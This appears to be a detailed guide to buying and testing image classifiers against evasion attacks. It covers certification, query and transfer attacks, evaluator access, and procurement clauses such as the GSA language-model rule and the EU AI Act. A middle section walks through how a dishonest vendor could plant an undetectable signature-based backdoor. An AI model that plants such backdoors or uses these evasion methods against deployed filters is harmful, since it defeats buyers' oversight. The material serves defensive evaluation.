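Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The bounds come from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

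With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A single colour value could move by 0.64 of its full range without changing the answer. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, each value can move by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, about a nineteenth of the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Such certificates are also unlikely to cover a rotated photograph.

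Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet give security, even within the certified distance. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may already be wrong. The evasive input (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) also has a certificate, because no change of up to 0.05 per feature will make the classifier flag it. A deployer cannot tell from that certificate whether somebody has tampered with the input.

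Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. A seller who learns that his photograph has a certified radius of 0.25 knows that smaller changes will not alter the classification, and he can watch the radius shrink as he approaches the decision boundary. A published certificate therefore works much like a confidence score, and they recommend showing it only to people with trusted access. They accept that an incomplete guarantee still improves security, but fear that deployers will drop other measures when they see the word "guarantee". They object mostly to how people describe and use certificates, since the mathematics is sound for the changes it covers.

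### Training settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

Even without a special defence, ordinary training settings affect robustness. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights at each step. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255 against a transfer attack that used ten surrogates and a Square Attack limited to 500 queries:

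| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.1 (the default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Best combination of settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to how smoothly the model's loss varies. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, and a query attack must change an input more to fool it. Surrogates are usually smooth too, so their gradients resemble the target's and attacks transfer easily. A low learning rate makes the target less like the surrogates, but smaller changes to an input can then fool it. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet.

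Tuning takes far less computing time than adversarial training, which can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model, but it protects much less against query attacks. Its benefit against transfer attacks may also depend on keeping the training settings secret. All ten surrogates used default settings, and an attacker who knew the vendor had chosen a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way.

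## Assessing a product before buying it

A robust model takes longer to train and makes more mistakes on honest sellers' photographs. Before paying for one, the public body needs to know how likely an attack is and how well each product would withstand it.

### Who can reach deployed models

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. They asked what third parties could reach:

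| Access for third parties | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Can send inputs and see the outputs, but nothing more | 32.8% |
| No access to inputs, outputs, model or training data | 25.1% |
| Can send inputs but not see the outputs | 7.4% |
| Other combinations | under 10% |
| Respondent left at least one question unanswered | 25.1% |

From these answers, the researchers estimate that third parties could attempt evasion against 4.1% of the systems with full access and against 34.6% without the model. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other organisations, which could give an outsider a good surrogate even if the final model was secret.

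About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and another 16% set no limit, while only 4.8% set the limit between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the 11 query attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and they conclude that researchers assume unrealistic query limits. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, as it was for at least 24% of the systems.

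These figures probably understate what an attacker could reach. The survey counted clients as part of the company, so a client who sells counterfeits would not appear as a third party. Respondents could also only report the channels they knew about. The survey didn't ask about confidence scores, and the answers about noticing attacks were too uninformative to use. Respondents' knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to the access they allowed, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an expert vendor has restricted its interface.

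### Evidence from real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also carried out the phishing-detector study in which attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images. Most of the web pages the detector was uncertain about were simply unlike anything in its training data, and the attackers' tricks were decades old.

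Such tricks can work with few queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the lower count may have taken more human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's labour.

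A deployed model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't see the result immediately. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders normally can't query network intrusion detectors, and that the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

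Successful evasion is hard to observe, however, because the system treats the input as ordinary. Studying the samples that a detector is unsure about misses those it confidently gets wrong. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, the average confidence in wrong answers was 97.6%. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. In Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn that a transfer attack may leave no visible traffic because the attacker does the probing offline.

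The evidence therefore shows that crude attacks are common and often sufficient, but it can't show that computed attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. They compare the average cost of errors per prediction:

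- Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If the two costs are equal, the models break even when z = A · p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined were on average 7.6 points less accurate than similar undefended ones, so few would meet this limit.

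The result depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same formulas allow a loss of 8.7 points, and the average robust model would be worth having. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They also note that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which the formulas leave out.

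Two further assumptions in the formulas favour the robust model. The first is that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the second is that the robust model is wrong no more often under attack than on ordinary inputs. The second is false for the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which is wrong about 6% of the time without an attack and 26% of the time under one.

Raff and colleagues consider evasion realistic for attackers who have limited knowledge, but impractical for those who need full access, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can alter a medical scan unnoticed could probably just alter the patient's record. They recommend cheaper measures first, such as identity checks, human-written rules and regular retraining. They make exceptions for:

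- organisations where a successful attack would bring a high reward, such as banks
- companies whose models become part of their customers' products
- governments and their suppliers

They also found robust models most useful after a breach had exposed a model, or where attackers could take apart a product on their own computers. One of their examples is the antivirus product Cylance, whose detector used a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms. An outsider could reverse-engineer the list and add text from it to malware.

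The public body falls under the exception for governments, but that exception exists because hostile states have enormous resources, which is hardly true of handbag counterfeiters. The body is better off estimating p and cₐ than relying on its status as a government body.

Random audits can help estimate p. If experts check 300 randomly chosen photographs and find no attacks, the public body can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of the total. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 photographs. The audit has to include photographs that the filter accepted, and experts may need to buy some of the goods to check whether they are genuine.

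### Why evaluators need more access than attackers

Suppose a vendor reports that a tester failed to evade the three-feature classifier with a budget of 0.3. If the tester didn't have the weights and tried only three of the eight possible combinations of changes, they had a 62.5% chance of missing the only one that works, so their failure would be weak evidence that the classifier is robust. A tester with the weights can calculate that any budget of at least 0.25 is enough to evade it.

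Testing a product against one attack measures its resistance only to that attack, however large the sample. If a query attack fails on all 100 test photographs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about 3% of the time, but a better attack might still succeed every time. Evaluators therefore need more access than the expected attacker, who may have months to improve his method or may later obtain the model's weights.

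Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each kind of access allows:

| Evaluator's access | Tests it adds |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Test sets, manual attacks, transfer attacks, gradient-free searches |
| Probabilities as well | Attacks guided by the probabilities |
| Any calculation on the model, without copying the weights | Gradient attacks, changes to the model's internal values, fine-tuning |
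| A copy of the weights | No further tests |
| Documents, source code and training data | Checks of the data, the methods and the vendor's own test results |

The fourth row matters in negotiations. A vendor can allow every technical test in the table without handing over the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret is not a good reason to refuse the tests.

A buyer with only query access also can't tell which part of a product stopped an attack. If an input filter blocked every altered photograph, the model behind it may have no resistance of its own, and the buyer would find out only when somebody got past the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test inputs can correct the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

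Full access gives a better estimate of the worst case, but hidden gradients can make a full-access attack fail even on a vulnerable model. A buyer should also ask for query and transfer attacks, and for the full-access test to be redone if either does better than the full-access attack.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the audited system behaves. A tester who examines only the weights could miss a badly chosen threshold, or a resizing step that removes the attacker's changes. The public body therefore needs both a full-access test of the model and a query test of the finished service.

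Evaluators of the most advanced AI systems often get much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access beyond queries is still very limited and depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query tests can't efficiently cover the huge number of possible inputs, so the results depend on the evaluator's technique. Both papers concern frontier models, whose evaluators may have little bargaining power. A public body can buy from another vendor if the first refuses access. But a vendor that built its filter on a language model hosted by another company may have no weights to show.

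### Where to run the test

Casper and colleagues describe a way to test a model on the vendor's own servers. The evaluator first develops the tests on a mock version of the model, then submits them for the vendor to run on the real one. The weights stay on the vendor's servers, although some results, such as gradients, can reveal them. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a vendor considers a request too revealing. The evaluator also has to trust the vendor to run the tests on the right model.

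A third-party evaluator can instead work on the vendor's premises with unrestricted access. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. To prevent leaks and conflicts of interest, they point to measures used in financial auditing, such as confidentiality agreements and independence rules. They also suggest that the vendor's employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how.

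A buyer should ask who ran a test, what access they had and which attacks they used. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some companies, including Google DeepMind, mention outside assessments without naming the assessors.

A secure enclave would reduce how much the vendor and the evaluator must trust each other. The vendor loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the attack program, and the enclave releases only agreed results, such as the success rate for each budget. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the model it tested. If the deployed service runs in an enclave too, the buyer can compare fingerprints to confirm that the service uses the tested model. But an evaluator who sees only success rates may not notice that an attack failed because of hidden gradients, so enclaves are better suited to repeat tests than to a first assessment.

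### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The vendor or one of its employees may have built in a secret way to evade the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company then sells applicants a service that slightly changes their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. An insider at the filter's vendor could offer the same kind of service to sellers of counterfeits.

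In their definition, the dishonest vendor produces a classifier h and a secret key. The key lets its holder turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h(x′) = −h(x), where the two possible answers are 1 and −1

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability separately for testers with query access and testers with full access.

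Against query access, a vendor can add an undetectable backdoor to any model by using digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. In the image filter, it could work like this:

1. The vendor builds a signature check into the model.
2. An ordinary photograph contains no valid signature, so the model answers normally.
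3. The insider changes the least important digits of some colour values so that they form a valid signature for the rest of the photograph.
4. The check succeeds, and the model gives the answer the insider wants.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, as does much of today's computer security. Without the secret key, a tester can't feasibly find even one photograph on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof covers only testers who query the model, so one who has the weights might find the signature check.

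The full-access result applies to a narrower group of models, including a type of network with one hidden layer. These models start from random numbers, and a dishonest vendor can plant a backdoor by tampering only with those numbers. Even a tester who sees the weights and the training data may be unable to detect it. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, which researchers believe but have not proved. One problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another involves finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors, so the result doesn't show that a vendor could hide one in any modern image filter.

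Where such a backdoor is possible, a classifier can pass every efficient robustness test even though every input has a nearby version that fools it. A full-access test is still useful against sellers who don't have the key, since they can't find those versions either, but it can't protect the buyer from the person who planted the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider three remedies:

- The vendor can prove that it carried out the agreed training with properly random numbers. This works if the buyer specifies the training method and only rents the computing power, but not if the buyer is paying for the vendor's expertise.
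- The buyer can train the model a little further. Backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
- The buyer can add random noise to every input. This requires a limit on how much the insider changes an input, and an insider who knows about the noise can plan for it.

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them first. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites one such paper, by Goldwasser and others (2025). A buyer can also run a sample of accepted photographs through a second filter from an unrelated vendor. A backdoor made for one model would be unlikely to fool another, and Marshall and colleagues recommend raising an alert when classifiers disagree strongly.

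### Comparing the four offers

The public body can now compare the offers for its counterfeit filter. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- Sellers try to get 40 altered photographs a month past the filter, each for a separate listing.
- Each fake listing that gets through costs the public $1,000 and earns the seller $500.
- A new shop account costs a seller $20, and the shop closes it after seven flagged photographs.
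- A transfer attack succeeds on 10% of uploads, or 50% if the filter is a fine-tuned version of a public model.
- A query attack on a real service takes ten times as many queries as in the laboratory.
- Getting a copy of the inspectors' app and extracting the model costs $2,000.

The comparison also assumes that anyone can open an account with the score service, but only the public body has an account with the decision-only service or the fine-tuned product. The fine-tuned product, like the decision-only service, is hosted and returns only a decision. The repair times are also assumed, and the losses are calculated as if sellers get all 40 listings through each month until the repair.

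| Offer | What a seller can observe | Cheapest computed attack | Price per success | Repair time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with scores | The score of any photograph | Square Attack at most | $0.73 or less | 1 month | $40,000 |
| Hosted, decision only | Which of his listings disappear | Transfer attack | $26 | 1 month | $40,000 |
| App | The whole model, once he has extracted it | Projected gradient descent | $8 over six months | 6 months | $240,000 |
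| Fine-tuned public model | The public model, and which listings disappear | Transfer attack from the public model | $3 | 3 months | $120,000 |

The $26 is the cost of the accounts used up for each success. At a 10% success rate, the seller fails nine times on average before succeeding, and each account lasts for seven failures, so a success uses up 9/7 of an account. For the app, the $2,000 is spread over 240 photographs. The app takes longest to repair because every inspector has to install the new version. The fine-tuned product may need a different base model.

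Who can open an account matters more here than whether the service returns scores. If the decision-only vendor also let anyone buy an account, RayS would cost the seller at most about $3.28 per photograph. If the score vendor accepted only the public body as a customer, the seller's cost per successful evasion would rise to $26, provided only staff could see the scores.

None of these prices would deter a seller who earns $500 per listing. With the decision-only service, he would lose money only if fewer than about one upload in 176 succeeded. The public body can use that rate as the pass mark for a transfer test. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is lower, the evaluator would need to test about 530 altered photographs without a single success. The result would apply only to the surrogates and methods tested.

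The cheapest attack on any of the products may need no computing at all. A seller can crop the photograph, blur the logo or show the bag from another angle. Every vendor should therefore face a manual test by people who know the counterfeit trade, as well as a full-access test of the model. The public body should also ask for a test specific to each offer:

- For the score service, a score-based attack that uploads ordinary image files through a normal customer account, with the vendor's monitoring switched on. The evaluator should repeat it with the scores hidden.
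- For the decision-only service, a label-only attack that counts flagged photographs, followed by the transfer test with several unrelated surrogates.
- For the app, an attempt by a mobile-security specialist to extract the model within a fixed number of days. Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government*, warned that users could reverse-engineer models on smartphones, so the full-access result should count as the app's expected performance even if the attempt fails.
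- For the fine-tuned product, transfer attacks from the exact base model and its close relatives. The evaluator should also try to give a fake the same internal features as an accepted photograph.

The query tests are cheap to run. At $1 per 1,000 queries, testing 200 photographs with 1,000 queries each costs $200, plus the evaluator's time. If 21% of the attacks succeed, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

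A buyer can also use the results to estimate whether a robust model would pay for itself. Suppose attacks always fool the ordinary filter but fool a robust one only 21% of the time, the rate for the best CIFAR-10 model. The robust filter would then prevent $31,600 of the $40,000 monthly loss. If it also wrongly flagged another 7.6% of legitimate photographs, and each took $2 of an official's time to check, it would break even at about 208,000 legitimate photographs a month. A public body that screens 50,000 would gain about $24,000 a month, before the extra cost of training, while one that screens a million would lose about $120,000. The buyer should replace the 21% and the 7.6% with the vendor's test results, because both figures come from tests on small research photographs rather than pictures of handbags.

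## Procurement rules and contract terms

The public body needs the vendor's agreement to run most of its tests, and a vendor that hides its system's scores today may start showing them next month. The contract has to cover both the tests and any such change. Public buyers usually start from official rules and standard clauses, which deal mostly with keeping the buyer's data confidential. Few cover what a system's outputs reveal about its model.

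### The US clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the US federal government use. On 28 September 2026 it issued clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation, on safeguarding data in large language model systems. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq (2026), it applies only if a purchase meets two conditions:

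- The government is buying a system in which language-model functionality is a "material feature".
- Government data goes directly into the language model or comes out of it.

The clause does not apply to a contract if the contractor uses a language model only in its own back office, or if the language model is incidental to the product. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools among the products covered.

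If the public body were a US agency buying through GSA, the clause would cover a counterfeit filter built on a general-purpose language model. It would not cover the four image filters the public body compared, although they face the same sellers. It is harder to tell whether the clause would cover a filter that feeds a language model's embeddings into a private classifier, because the language model never generates a reply.

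Contractors must use best efforts to vet their subcontractors and must pass the relevant requirements down to any subcontractor that handles government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor remains responsible even if another company controls the model. That article gives most of the deadlines below, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, gives the seven-day one.

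| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 calendar days before |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes outputs less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
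| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its published regulation for a whole category of contracts. The memo that governs these deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), lets contracting officers decide whether to add new terms to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow, so the text may change again. GSA also planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order.

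### From the March draft to the final text

GSA published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026, revised it in June and took comments until 3 August. The March text covered all kinds of AI systems and would have included the image filters.

| Matter | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | Language models that are a material feature of the purchase |
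| Companies behind the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the system, even without a subcontract | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Steps between input and output | Summary, with the reasons for choosing a model and links to the sources retrieved | Summary of the steps the system records |
| Foreign components | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
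| Logs | Part of the government's data, except purely technical records | Outside the definition of data outputs |

Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) explains that GSA limited the rules to language models in June, after companies complained that the March draft was too broad. The June draft also divided suppliers into four roles, with a separate clause for each. GSA dropped those clauses from the final version, although Mondaq notes that the text still mentions the four roles without defining them.

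The narrower scope greatly reduces paperwork for contractors. It also excludes malware detectors, face-matching tools and image filters, even though researchers have measured evasion most thoroughly on such classifiers.

### What the clause does about evasion

The clause is mainly about protecting government data, and its main duties do not limit what an attacker can learn from a system's answers. One duty adds an output. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records. The government must be able to access it through the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface that also carries an audit trail.

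An inspector could learn from the summary that the model had opened a web page linked from a listing, which might expose an injected instruction. The summary would also help a seller as much as a reasoning trace would. The clause gives the summary to the government, so the agency has to keep it out of its rejection messages.

It is less clear whether a successful evasion counts as a security incident. The duty to report covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. An agency could argue that the attack damaged the integrity of an output, the wrong verdict of "genuine". A vendor could answer that nobody stole or altered any records. Even if the agency is right, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when somebody discovers the incident, and a transfer attack looks like an ordinary upload.

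The testing provision is more useful. As Will reports, the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include evasion. The March draft also required contractors to supply tools for testing the production system automatically, and let the government keep its test data secret, which stops a vendor from tailoring the product to the test. However, an automated benchmark only sends inputs and records outputs, so an agency that wants a gradient-based attack must negotiate for it separately.

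The notice periods also have a gap. Thirty days' notice of a new model gives the agency time to test it, but a vendor might not regard a new confidence field on the same model as a material change. Even if the vendor decided that the field weakened its safeguards, it could wait up to seven days to give notice. At the slow end of the earlier estimates, a score-based attack on a live service takes 24 minutes per photograph, so one seller could disguise about 400 photographs in that week.

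### Other US rules

Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies more broadly. It covers federal purchases of AI in general, including image filters, but exempts national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain some AI. It applies to solicitations issued since October 2025. Agencies must address data use, intellectual property, dependence on one vendor and continued testing in their contracts, and they should consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Legal 500 still cited the memorandum as federal policy in late October 2026. The memorandum gives agencies good grounds for demanding tests, but leaves them to decide whether a product should return scores or explanations.

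Congress added AI security provisions for defence purchases to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on threats specific to AI, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and model extraction. Section 1513 requires the department to create a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for it, and to write that framework into its purchasing rules. Neither section binds contractors directly, so bidders should check which security terms the solicitation contains.

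### The EU's AI Act and model clauses

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, confidentiality attacks, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Confidentiality attacks could include model extraction.

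The article sets no perturbation budget, query budget or pass mark, and does not require providers to withhold scores. A provider could comply with a robust model, a restricted interface or a combination of measures, as long as they suit the risk. Article 13 helps buyers more directly because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A buyer can then ask what access the testers had.

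These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A filter for counterfeit handbags probably won't count as high-risk under either heading, although a police tool that assesses evidence might. The public body would therefore have to write the protections of Article 15 into its contract.

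A buyer could start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a main contract that covers matters such as price and liability. The full version follows the EU AI Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity but leaves the parties to describe the actual measures. A buyer who copies the clauses without filling in those details gets a general promise of security that doesn't specify anything about scores or tests.

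### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. That year, ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code, and later a European Standard, EN 304 223. All three are voluntary, but a buyer can make them binding by requiring compliance in the contract. They cover image classifiers as well as language models.

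They also come closest to regulating what an interface reveals. A developer that offers a programming interface to outside customers must protect it against attacks, and the code suggests limiting the rate of access. Developers should also check that outputs do not let users reverse-engineer non-public parts of the model. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement, so a vendor could comply with the code without making this check. A buyer can make the check compulsory in the contract.

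The code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also suggests giving operators preview access and numbered versions of the interface so they can assess a change before they have to adopt it. These provisions suit the filter well, but complying with the ETSI standard does not by itself satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. The EU is preparing other standards for that article.

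### Terms on what the interface shows

Since none of these rules requires a full account of a product's outputs, the public body should ask for a list of every output field and who can see it. For the counterfeit filter, the list might begin like this:

| Output | Inspectors | The shop's software | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Only through what happens to the listing |
| Confidence score | On request | No | No |
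| Part of the photograph that caused the flag | On request | No | No |
| General reason, such as "suspected counterfeit" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error code and processing time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model version | Yes | No | No |

The list should include logs, exported files, error messages and email headers, where Proofpoint's filter exposed its scores.

Scores and explanations should be off by default, and the vendor should enable them only for named roles at the buyer's written request. Otherwise, every account could have access to scores that nobody needs. The contract should define "score" to include the top answer's confidence, because in a filter with two possible answers, that number reveals the confidence in both. However, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a listing to give the seller a statement of reasons and disclose any use of automated tools.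 A general reason would probably reveal much less than a heat map of the handbag, and the buyer should check the wording with a lawyer.

The vendor should also give notice, for example 30 days, before it adds fields, rounds scores more finely, raises query limits, or otherwise changes the interface. The same notice should apply before it lets new kinds of customer open accounts, because account access affected the cost of an attack more than scores did when the public body compared its offers. Notice also gives inspectors time to adjust if the vendor withdraws the scores. The vendor could make an emergency security fix without advance notice if it tells the buyer immediately.

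The contract should name the base model and its version, and list the parts the vendor has changed. Evaluators need this information to choose realistic surrogates, and buyers can use it to identify which security warnings to follow. If the vendor wants confidentiality, it can give the name to the buyer and the evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement.

### Terms on logs and testing

The buyer needs access to query logs to investigate an attack. For each query, the log should record the time, account, decision, score, model version and a fingerprint of the photograph. The contract should state who owns the logs and how long the vendor keeps them. The GSA clause's definition of data outputs doesn't cover logs, so an agency can't assume it owns them. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that contractors must have audit logging, but a log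 that records only staff logins would not help find a query attack.

An alert threshold needs a specific value and someone to respond to the alerts. Suppose 10,000 accounts use the service in a month and 20 belong to attackers. If the detector catches 15 of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, it produces about 115 alerts, and 13% of them are real. Automatic suspension would lock out about 100 honest dealers. The buyer should use records of normal use to set the threshold, agree how soon somebody reviews an alert, and keep the right to adjust the threshold. Fast attacks can finish after a dozen queries, so the contract should not treat an absence of alerts as proof that nobody attacked.

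The right to test must state what access the evaluator gets. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, recommend testing high-risk systems under both white-box and black-box assumptions before deployment, with attacks adapted to the defences. For the filter, the public body could write:

- The evaluator may run gradient-based attacks on the exact production model, on the vendor's servers and without copying the weights.
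- The evaluator may run query and transfer attacks on the finished service through an ordinary customer account, with monitoring switched on.
- The vendor will obtain permission for these tests from any company that hosts the model.

The last term matters because many online services forbid attempts to attack or reverse-engineer them, and evaluators without permission could lose their account or face a legal claim. The GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms between the contractor and the government, but it may not cover what an outside evaluator can do on a third company's servers.

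The vendor should also repeat the tests after an update, and the contract should define what counts as a worse result. Suppose attacks succeed on 42 of 200 photographs before an update and on 56 of another 200 afterwards. The success rate has risen from 21% to 28%, but the standard error of the difference is 4.3 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 photographs in each test, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the same rise would be convincing. Testing the same photographs both times usually makes the comparison more precise, but the evaluator should add some new photographs because the vendor may have trained the updated model on the old ones.

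The system should be retested after any change to the model, the decision threshold or the way the service resizes photographs, since each can alter the result of an attack. A new colour scheme for the inspectors' screen doesn't require a retest. The vendor should keep the previous version available until the buyer accepts the new one, unless the vendor has withdrawn it to fix a serious flaw.

### When a supplier controls the model

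A vendor that builds the filter on another company's model can't see every change to that model, and the public buyer has no contract with the model's supplier. The main contract should therefore make the vendor answerable for the whole product and require it to get matching promises from the supplier on change notices, incidents and tests. If the supplier refuses any of these, the vendor should tell the buyer before signing, while the buyer can still choose another offer.

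The contract should also set out what happens after a failure. Under the GSA clause, the government can suspend use of the language model at any time, which would let an agency react at once to leaked weights or a new attack. If the government terminates a contract for the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for the cost of taking the system out of service is capped at 25% of the affected order. The cap doesn't apply to harm from fakes that got through, but standard US terms for commercial purchases exclude such consequential losses unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Because no vendor can sensibly guarantee that nobody will ever evade its filter, an agency that wants compensation needs a warranty tied to something measurable, such as a result in the agreed attack test.

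Payment alone doesn't restore the service, so the buyer also needs to be able to switch suppliers. Legal 500 reports that GSA contractors must support the export of government data in open formats and delete the data when the contract ends. Deletion normally covers fine-tuned weights and embeddings. This leaves fewer copies that could leak, but the public body should export its logs and test photographs first, since it will need them to test a replacement.

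### What contractors object to

Several objections to the GSA clause would also apply to the terms proposed here. On cost, the contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA to phase in the requirements and reduce the compliance burden. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) said that under the March draft, contractors would have had to list every AI system they used, including internal tools, and check every agreement with an AI provider. It argued that the expected 60 days was too short for a company starting from scratch.

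GSA responded by excluding internal tools and letting contractors rely on subcontractors' attestations and existing audits. According to Mondaq, reports filed under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, can also serve as incident notices if they contain much the same information. But the clause took effect only three weeks after GSA issued it, so new bidders got little of the preparation time PSC had wanted.

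The cost of the evasion terms depends mostly on how often the vendor must repeat the tests. A list of output fields should be cheap, because the vendor's engineers have to know the fields anyway. If each query test cost $1,000, a vendor that updated its model every week would spend $52,000 a year on queries alone and would pass that on to its customers. The parties could agree on a small test for routine updates and a full test when the base model changes.

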